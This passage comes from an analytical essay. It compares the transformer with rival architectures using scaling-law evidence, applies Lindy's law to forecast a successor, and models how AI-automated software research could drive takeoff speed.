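The transformer itself had to overtake an incumbent, the LSTM, so its history can show how much a small test reveals. In December 2017, a few months after the transformer appeared, researchers at Baidu published results that misleadingly suggested architecture has little effect on how fast models improve with scale. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) compared two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure, training each to predict words on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset. Loss fell at almost the same rate for all three as the training set grew, with exponents within 1% of −0.0656. (These exponents measure gains from more text, so they are not comparable with exponents for compute.) Doubling the LSTM's depth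 raised its loss by about 1.5% at every dataset size but did not change the exponent.

Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in speech recognition and concluded that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper. If so, researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the winner to keep its lead at any size. But every language model in the study was recurrent, so it gave good evidence that related architectures scale alike but did not test the transformer.

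Gundlach and colleagues later ran that comparison. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss. The exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer, and the statistical error on each was at most 0.001. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows with scale:

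| Point of comparison | Times more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute budgets of 2017 | about 77 |
| Compute budgets of 2023, extrapolated, against an older transformer recipe | 352 |

Earlier estimates of the gain at the time of the switch were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold, which is in reasonable agreement.

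So a small test would have shown the transformer ahead, but would have understated its advantage at 2017 budgets about tenfold. A series of small tests at different sizes would have been much better, because it would have shown how the advantage grew with size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2017, so cost was no obstacle, but lack of knowledge may have been. Gundlach and colleagues report that they could hardly scale a transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, an older training method, unless the batches were small. A researcher in 2017 with the wrong settings might have concluded that the new design did not work.

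The result may also understate how well LSTMs perform. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and accept that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or change the slope. They also left out modern descendants such as xLSTM, which had lower loss than transformers in the comparison by Beck and colleagues.

The transformer might have looked worse than the LSTM in a small enough test, since the two fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOPs when extended downward. That is a thousand times below the smallest runs in the fit, and the extension is doubtful because Hestness and colleagues found that models trained on very little data do hardly better than guessing, and power laws fail there. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt at small scale and help at large scale, but the comparison between the LSTM and the transformer shows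 no such reversal within the range that anybody has measured.

When transformers overtook LSTMs, the LSTM's multiple grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. If diffusion were overtaking autoregression the same way, its multiple would have fallen nearly threefold over the range of budgets that Wang and colleagues covered. For the split network with 32-token blocks, it fell only from about 8.1 at the smallest budget to 7.8 at the largest. The 8.1 figure relies on extending the autoregressive curve. Diffusion might still have a slightly steeper curve, but these results rule out a difference as large as the one between transformers and LSTMs.

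In Gundlach's study, the exponent is −0.093 for modern transformers and −0.089 for early ones. The difference, 0.004, is as large as the one between plain masked diffusion and autoregression, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as close to nothing.

### Counting research as well as results

To estimate returns to research, one would plot the compute multiple against cumulative work on the approach. A plot against time is easier to make, but it can be very misleading.

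Suppose r is 1 for both diffusion and transformers. Cumulative research on diffusion doubles every year, and research on transformers doubles every two years. Diffusion's efficiency then doubles every year and the transformer's every two years, so a multiple of 8 halves every two years and disappears in six. Yet both approaches give the same return on research. The smaller community is growing faster, as small communities easily can, and diffusion would stop catching up once the growth rates evened out. In general, the number of times the multiple halves in a year is

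(r of the newcomer × its research doublings per year) − (r of the transformer × its research doublings per year)

Only a high r keeps working after the newcomer becomes a large field.

The diffusion results allow a rough attempt at estimating r. Between Nie's study in October 2024 and Wang's in October 2026, block training and the split network cut the multiple from 12.8 to 7.8, measured against the same kind of transformer, which is about 0.7 doublings in efficiency. If cumulative research on diffusion language models doubled once in those two years, r is about 0.7. If it doubled three times, r is about 0.24. Without a count of that research, the measured gain is compatible with either value.

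It is unclear even which research to count. A diffusion model uses the transformer's layers, optimisers, data and chips, so it inherits most of the work that went into them. Suppose that work came to 10,000 person-years, and research on diffusion itself then grew from 100 person-years to 200. If only the diffusion research counts, the total doubled, and suppose the resulting gain gives an r of 0.7. If the inherited work counts too, the total rose by about 1%, and the same gain gives an r of about 50. Neither figure is enough to predict what the next 100 person-years will bring. The first at least matches how forecasters treat a separate field, but it leaves out the inherited work that made the quick gain possible.

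Few published figures measure research effort, and the obvious sources do not give a usable count of papers. For *Discrete Diffusion Models*, for example, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered work on diffusion over text, proteins and other discrete data from 2021 to early 2026 by following citations, and they do not claim to have found everything. Their framework also covers molecules and images, so a count based on it would not isolate language models. Counts of researchers would miss those in closed laboratories.

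Compute is easier to count within one study. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, about 1,500 of them (1%) for autoregressive models. The rest went to diffusion, much of it to finding the best split between encoder and decoder. This fairly illustrates how research on a young approach differs from research on an old one, where earlier groups have already worked out how to build and train the models. But the figures cover one project and leave out the compute used in earlier diffusion work.

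The baseline for the multiple matters as much as the effort. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' advantage over plain transformers stays at a factor of 2. The developers of a trailing approach can therefore report rapid progress against their own earlier models while making none against the transformer. Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3, for example, uses its own Kimi K2 as the baseline.

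Rising compute can also be mistaken for research progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, says that many past improvements to pretraining saved more compute at larger scale. It treats this as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from the past. If a laboratory discovers an improvement and then grows its budget tenfold, part of the later gain comes from the larger budget. A clean estimate of r would hold the compute used in each comparison fixed as research accumulates. The correction could be large, since Gundlach estimates that 88% of the (logarithmic) gain between LSTMs and the transformers of 2023 came from improvements that grow with scale. That figure is shaky, though, because changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total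 gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as about 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed at a measured point.

### Other tests, and how they mislead

A forecaster who cannot measure either kind of return directly has several indirect tests.

**Equally tuned baselines.** Both approaches should be tuned with equal care, including settings such as learning rate and batch size. Poor tuning can make a good approach look worse than it is. Gundlach's small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the settings recommended in 2017 and 5.9 without dropout. Wang and colleagues kept Nie's fixed settings at every budget. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the best batch size for diffusion grows almost in proportion to the training text, so a fixed batch size will suit some budgets better than others and distort the curve. The diffusion studies also differ on how to divide compute between a larger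 model and more text. A new approach can look better than it is if its inventors tune it for months and compare it with a standard transformer. Bae's hybrids, for instance, had almost no lead over a transformer with better attention.

**Runs at large scale** test an extrapolation directly and can expose weaknesses that small runs hide, as MiniMax found with its hybrid. A gap can also close and then reopen. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, a Google DeepMind team showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. By Gundlach's formula, the older recipe wastes compute by a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, almost nothing at 10¹⁸ and about 3.4 at 10²². Anyone who had followed the gap from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ would have expected it to stay closed. Large runs are so expensive that developers usually publish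 no matching transformer for comparison, as with Kimi K3.

A fitted curve is more trustworthy if it predicts a run that wasn't used to fit it. In Wang's check at three times the largest fitted budget, all three designs came out about 1.1% worse than predicted, but the gaps between diffusion and autoregression were within 2% of the forecast. This is a weak test of whether the curves cross, because two nearly parallel curves would pass it either way. The larger check by von Rütte and colleagues supports the shape of diffusion's curve, but it didn't include an autoregressive model for comparison, so the gap remains uncertain.

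Years of engineering have gone into hardware and software that run transformers fast. Yuan and colleagues list mature software for generating text among the advantages of autoregressive models. Comparing approaches by FLOPs instead of running time removes this advantage, which helps in judging a young approach because its software may catch up. But it can also hide a lasting advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the best-known improvements save time without changing the number of operations. A design that cannot use parallel chips well, such as the LSTM, will be slow whatever its FLOP count. It is unclear whether Mamba-3, which is slow to train on present chips, has the same problem.

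**Transfer to transformers.** If a newcomer's advantage comes from a technique that transformers can adopt, it improves both and the gap remains, as happened with recurrent layers and with world prediction in robots. But a technique that helps a newcomer a lot may help transformers much less if they already have a similar one. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

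**Adoption by companies.** A company that spends a training budget on a new design risks more than a researcher who publishes a benchmark. Several developers have taken that risk with hybrids. The largest diffusion model that Wang and colleagues list, LLaDA2.0, has 100 billion parameters, and most of the others have 30 billion or fewer. Adoption lags behind evidence, though, and may reflect running costs instead of training efficiency. A company may also delay adopting a good design to avoid changing too much at once, as Moonshot did with K3's remaining attention layers.

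### How the candidates score

Diffusion is the only candidate whose slope has been measured well enough to argue about its sign. A controlled run at 10²² FLOPs with a retuned autoregressive baseline would narrow the disagreement considerably. The fitted law for the split network with 32-token blocks predicts that diffusion should still need about 7.5 times as much compute as the baseline to match it at that scale. If diffusion had the kind of advantage over autoregression that transformers had over LSTMs, the multiple would be close to 1.3. A result of 4 or 5 would be the first good evidence of rising returns to compute.

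Hybrids do best on the remaining tests, but partly because they are still part transformer. A dash in the table marks a missing measurement.

| Test | Pure recurrent models | Hybrids | Diffusion language models | World models | Neurosymbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper gain from compute | No sign; Mamba-3's lead is flat | – | Tiny, and its sign depends on the floor | No shared loss to measure | – |
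| Larger gain from research | – | – | Multiple fell, effort uncounted | – | – |
| Beats an equally tuned transformer | On loss, but not on lookup | At small scale; disputed at large | Only on repeated text | In one small robot study, as an addition | Untested against the strongest models |
| Works at large scale | Untested | Yes, in Kimi K3 | Untested at the frontier | Untested | Yes, when built on frontier models |
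| Predictions hold on new runs | – | – | Yes, for the gap at 3 times the compute | – | Land correctly predicted a shrinking lead |
| Speed on present hardware | Slow to train, fast on long text | Fast on long text | Fast in small batches | Slow when planning | Cheap on narrow tasks |
| Transformers cannot copy the gain | No; hybrids did | No | Disputed | No; robot policies did | No; coding agents did |
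| Adoption by paying developers | Little | Several large developers | Mostly models under 100 billion parameters | Mostly research | Common, as tools for language models |

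## How soon might a successor arrive, and who expects one?

Nobody has measured any trailing approach well enough to predict when it will overtake the transformer. Forecasters can instead base an estimate on how much time usually passes between advances as large as the transformer.

### The Lindy estimate

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used Lindy's law to reply to people who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of general human ability, needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer one should expect it to last.

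Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the law with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it probably won't erupt in the next hour, because that would mean the visitor had arrived at the very end of an enormous cycle. If the sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose the transformer will stand for T years in total, t of them have passed, and today is a random moment in that period. The fraction that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The transformer lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). So

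chance of lasting s more years = t/(t + s)

The transformer is nine years old. Its chance of lasting three more years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by 2029. That chance reaches 50% after nine years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the age is 16 years and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that people who think AGI needs such an advance should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think language models will lead to AGI expect AGI to arrive.

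### What the 25% depends on

The estimate depends on whether Lindy's law gives the median or the mean remaining lifetime. In this formula, nine more years is the median. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, but his example uses the median. He gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two years. If nine years were the mean instead, very long lifetimes would have to be rarer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the chance of lasting s more years in that case as (t/(t + s))², where t is the current age. That would give a 44% chance of a successor by 2029.

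Old things also don't always outlast new ones. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) reports that among even-toed hoofed mammals, a species' chance of extinction does not depend on its age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that older facts were less likely to be replaced by newer ones in all six groups of Wikipedia facts and in nine of ten groups of simulated medical records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors change on a fixed schedule.

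The formula can still hold despite this objection, because it also follows from assuming that successors arrive at a constant but unknown rate. If all rates seemed equally plausible at the start, nine years without a successor make the high rates unlikely, and averaging over the rates, weighted by their updated probabilities, gives t/(t + s) again.

A bigger problem for the law is that forecasters know something about the process. Alexander recommends it only for cases of true ignorance, and he gives the airspeed record as a counterexample because an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast ramjets would ever go. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a forum post, similarly objects to extrapolating AI revenue without a causal reason for the growth. Forecasters know that none of the transformer's rivals has clearly improved faster with added compute than the transformer. That should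 lower the three-year chance for the known candidates, but it is no evidence about a design that nobody has tried.

The starting event matters even more. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to modern language models, and each gives a different forecast:

| Latest advance that counts | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
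| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Each row gives a forecast for a different event, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as an advance equal to the transformer. If it means saving as much compute as the transformer did over the LSTM, none of today's candidates is close. If it means an equal gain in what AI can do, reasoning models may already qualify, but they are transformers. The next great advance could also be built on transformers, so the 25% probably overstates the chance that something replaces them by 2029.

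The estimate may also be better based on the amount of research done than on years elapsed. Suppose each unit of research is equally likely to produce a successor, and yearly research has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. The next three years would then contain 8/7 as much research as the last nine combined, and the chance of a successor by 2029 would be 8/15, or 53%. Harder remaining ideas would lower that chance. It would return to 25% if each unit of future research were 3.4 times less likely to succeed.

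Alexander expects growth in research to shorten the wait overall, partly because AI systems will soon add to that research, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound. He may be right about AI research in general, but research that might produce a successor could be growing much more slowly than the field.

### Who thinks a successor is needed

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, believes the field has become too narrow. At a TED AI conference in October 2025, he said he was sharply cutting back his own work on transformers because money and competition had crowded researchers into the same small area. He said the transformer itself came out of informal conversations among people free to choose their own problems. Jones has a stake in the argument because he co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo laboratory that explores alternatives to transformers.

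LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that the next breakthrough will not come from ever-larger language models, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. His company's position is milder and would not require world models to overtake language models. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, AMI presents world models as a complement to language models, whereas LeCun had earlier stressed the limits of language models themselves.

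Marcus thinks coding agents have already begun the change he wants. In Alexander's terms, Marcus's full programme would be an advance on the scale of deep learning, while LeCun's would be closer to the scale of the transformer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects a successor. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, he told a room of students he would bet on a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. His company has perhaps the most invested in transformers, so he was not promoting a rival product. But he was betting only that such a design exists, and he could still think that transformers will reach AGI first.

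Dubach's own case rests on theorems. One result he cites shows that exact attention must take quadratic time unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Another, by Kalai and Vempala, shows that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes state falsehoods. He overstates these results when he calls them a proven ceiling on the transformer. Sparse attention avoids the first by not computing attention exactly, and the second applies to any calibrated language model, so it would limit a recurrent successor too.

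The best-known survey on the question appears in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey drew 475 respondents, most of them academics. The phrase "current AI approaches" is vague, so someone who thinks a transformer needs only a better training method could give the same answer as LeCun. The question also did not cover when a new approach might come, and the answers predate the reasoning and agent results of 2026.

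### Who thinks current methods will do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Morgan Stanley audience in March 2026 that he did not see a wall ahead, according to Dubach. Dubach takes him to mean progress from reinforcement learning and from the compute models use while answering, and argues that gains from pretraining are flattening. He cites OpenAI's Orion, released as GPT-4.5, which reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training and gained little from the rest. That was a fair reading at the time, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so Orion now looks more like one disappointing run than a sign that pretraining gains are ending.

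Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that frontier laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while more compute still produces better language models. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate from wherever language models stopped. His position does not depend on whether transformers can reach AGI.

The first half of this is mostly right, although Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia adopted recurrent layers without waiting for scaling to stall. "A few months" looks optimistic for a bigger change than theirs. MiniMax discovered its hybrid's weakness only at scale, and a laboratory in a hurry would have to find such problems in a design that has been used much less.

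### Money and hardware

AMI's $1.03 billion round valued the company at $3.5 billion, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Dubach reports that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is valued at $32 billion with about 20 employees and no revenue. Dubach interprets this valuation as a bet that the next major advance in AI needs a new architecture. Sutskever said in 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, but the company has not announced what it is building.

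These sums are large for research but small for training frontier models. Dubach puts the cost of a major Orion training run at $500 million or more, so AMI's round would pay for about two, though another figure in his essay implies a cost of about $150 million per run. The largest investments still go to language-model companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each spending heavily to extend the approach, according to Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден*, a Bulgarian summary of a Quartz article. Google also funds world models, so a breakthrough in them need not come from an outside laboratory.

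Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports LeCun's warning of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI laboratories raise their prices. A crash would weaken the incumbent laboratories, but it would probably hurt start-ups without revenue sooner. Cheaper designs could still benefit, since laboratories short of money would care more about running costs.

Existing chips also limit which designs could replace the transformer. Dubach argues that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on graphics chips, and that an architecture that doubled benchmark scores but ran three times worse would not be adopted. This favours designs that use idle parts of current chips, such as diffusion and Mamba-3. A design that needed a new kind of chip would have to wait years for it.

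### AI systems that search for architectures

AI agents could test designs that researchers neglect, but their early successes have been improvements to the transformer. Dubach describes AutoResearch, a 630-line program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It lets an agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and repeat. On Karpathy's well-tuned code, the agent found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and together cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by 11%. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, sped up one component of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

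In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra to propose changes to Gated DeltaNet-2, a rival to the transformer and a successor to the recurrent layer that Mamba-3 competed with. Each agent had a written background in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. When an agent proposed a change, two others reviewed it and another wrote the code. The software then trained a model of 150 million parameters and scored it on prediction, common sense and retrieval. Agents whose ideas had recently beaten the team's best got more turns, but some turns were reserved for agents that had tried less.

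In 80 attempts, the team trained and scored 63 designs. The best design adds one list of numbers to the layer's matrix memory to hold what the stored values have in common. If the values were 103, 108 and 101, the list could hold 104, and the matrix would only need to store −1, 4 and −3. One agent had updated the matrix before the list, which improved prediction but hurt retrieval. Another noticed the trade-off and updated the list first.

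At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new layer beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, with a perplexity of 15.74 against 16.05 on Wikipedia text and 54.5% against 52.7% on common sense. Its retrieval gain mostly disappeared on the full test, because the search had partly fitted the quick test that guided it. The new layer scored 50.0% against 28.9% on the quick test, but on the full test it scored 29.8% against 25.8% at the small size and 67.3% against 66.9% at the large one. Liu and colleagues compared the design only with other linear-attention layers, so the result does not show whether it narrows the gap with the transformer. Their agents could change only how the layer's memory works, so the search could not have found a diffusion or world model.

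By the usual rule of thumb, training all 63 models in the search took under 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶-FLOP run. Variety in the team's backgrounds also seemed to help, which supports Jones's complaint about crowding. Without it, the team's best design scored about half as high on the search's combined measure, and the team stopped improving after attempt 22. That comparison rests on one run of each kind, so luck could explain some of the difference.

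A single agent working alone did less well. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that designed an unusual image-recognition network over ten weeks, using about 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours. One early idea produced about 80% of the gain on a small benchmark. Dozens of later experiments added little until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and made other changes. The final design scored below the best networks on ImageNet, a large image benchmark.

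Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on a rule that kept a change only if it immediately beat the current best. Such a rule would discard any design that needs several changes before it works. It might have discarded the transformer, which scaled badly with an older training method. AutoResearch and many similar systems select changes in much the same way. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) adds a useful control by running as many experiments on randomly chosen designs as on the agent's, which separates the agent's judgement from the benefit of trying many designs.

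AI agents can make small tests cheap, but not the large training run that would confirm a result. Few organisations can afford such a run at frontier scale, and most of those that can have built their business on transformers.

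## How do takeoff estimates depend on the returns to software research?

AI agents already find small improvements to AI software, and they may eventually do most of the research themselves. Takeoff speed is how fast AI progresses from then on. It depends heavily on r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, AI systems that improve their own software do so faster and faster if r is above 1, and progress gradually slows if r is below 1.

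### Why the threshold is 1

Today people do most AI research, so better software adds little to the amount of research. Once AI systems do the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

Two equations describe the contest between these forces:

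S = a × R^r

research added per month = b × S

S is the level of the software, R is cumulative research input, and a and b are constants. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1, for example, R has to go from 100 to 200 and then from 200 to 400, so the second doubling takes twice as much work as the first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but a workforce twice as large does it. Therefore

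time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2 = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last but only 0.71 times as long. Progress can therefore speed up while improvements get harder to find, a point that *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes about technology in general.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r in the same way and gives examples in which software first doubles in one month. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last (41 days, then 55, 74 and 100), and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last (19 days, then 12, 7.6 and 4.8). If r stayed at 3, the doubling times would add up to less than three months,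 after which the software would be infinitely good. In reality, r must eventually fall, because fixed hardware limits how much software can improve.

Economists use a slightly different measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of current research effort, whereas r uses the growth rate of cumulative effort. When effort has grown steadily for a long time, current and cumulative effort grow at the same rate, so the measures agree.

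### Estimates from past software

Forecasters can estimate r before AI systems take over research by looking at what human researchers achieved. Eth and Davidson collect such estimates, most of them from Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
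| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Only the chess estimate is below 1, but the estimates differ more than fourfold across fields. Image recognition is the field closest to modern AI, and its estimated range extends below 1. Epoch measures research by the number of researchers in the field, so a change in their average ability would distort the result. The image-recognition estimate also concerns the compute needed for training, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use a trained model.

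The estimate for algorithms in general is the weakest. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Few of those programmers and graduates worked on better algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of research effort.

For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a preliminary Epoch analysis that estimated r to be at least as high as it is for image recognition. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

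Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Post-training and other techniques multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 because a loop that runs on software alone would not have a growing supply of chips. The final range allows for either accelerating or slowing progress.

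### Separating researchers from chips

That last adjustment addresses the largest weakness in the estimates. In the past, AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grew about threefold a year, so it's hard to tell from the record which of them produced the progress. In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips stays the same.

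If researchers and compute for experiments have each doubled four times while software doubled six times, r appears to be 1.5. But if the two inputs matter equally, so that research input is the square root of labour times compute, doubling labour alone raises research input by only 41%, or half a doubling. The r that applies to the loop is then 0.75, so progress slows down.

More generally, research input can be written as

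labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

and the r that matters with fixed chips is α times the historical r. Under certain assumptions, α can be inferred from spending. A company that spends its budget well would move money from chips to researchers, or back, until an extra dollar on either helped equally. In this formula, labour's share of the cost then equals α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With α at one third, only the two highest estimates in the table would stay above 1. But the cost figure includes the chips for final training runs as well as for experiments, so it is a rough guide at best.

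The formula may also overstate the potential for takeoff, because it assumes that more research labour can always make up for less compute. If each new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for compute was inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If each doubling in efficiency doubles the number of experiments, then compute for experiments effectively grows along with labour, and r keeps its full value. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

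This argument works if small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But the weakness in MiniMax's hybrid appeared only in larger models. If many discoveries need frontier-scale runs, reducing the compute that small experiments need won't help much.

A related worry is that many past improvements saved more compute at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the compute available for training, so with a fixed supply of chips the AI eventually stops improving. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute budgets kept growing. AI researchers with a fixed budget would have reason to look for methods that work well within it.

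### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses r to simulate the period after AI has fully automated AI research. It assumes that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that the company's compute then stays constant. The model has three main inputs.

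The study assumes that software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The company has 900 times as much research labour, so the median already reflects a large drag from shortages of compute. One source for these figures is a survey of five researchers, who guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. The geometric mean of their guesses was 5, which the study converts to 10 for software alone.

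Davidson and Houlden estimate that r, the returns to software research, lies between 0.4 and 3.6 after adjusting for fixed compute, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%.

Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches a ceiling. The study estimates that a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOPs could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and guesses how much further AI could go. The model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

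The following example uses middling values and the doubling formula above. Software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up gives a first doubling in 11 days. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 powers of ten away, there are about 37 doublings to go, and r falls below 1 after seven. The doubling time shrinks to a little over seven days and then lengthens. About 20 doublings fit into the first year, which is five years of software progress at the recent pace. At a constant 11 days per doubling, 32 would have fitted. In this example, then, the initial jump produces most of the gain, and the approach to the ceiling costs more than the early acceleration adds. (The full model has a fourth input, for researchers who duplicate one another's work, which softens both the acceleration and the slowdown.)

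Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from the whole ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from software and compute together. The study attributes half of those gains to software, so making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

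The study concludes that progress over the year could easily be three times as fast as before, and possibly ten times, but that it "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". Effective compute, which combines better software with more chips, has grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress would need software to become 10³⁰ times as efficient, far beyond the assumed ceiling. A new paradigm might allow large gains with less effective compute, and could also have a different r.

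Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. The distance to the ceiling is mostly guesswork, and they cite sceptics who doubt that such a loop would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Training time is another constraint, since each improved model may need months of training before it can help build the next. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could make runs three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for better models. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head towards infinity in finite time only if the time each cycle of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Progress can be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

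### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI systems alone could keep accelerating progress, with no growth in staff or compute. Faster progress is not enough to show this, because it can also come from more investment. OpenAI, for instance, credits its recent pretraining gains mainly to investment in research and compute.

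Their condition allows for AI that does only part of the research:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first factor is about 1 on their estimate and the third is about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

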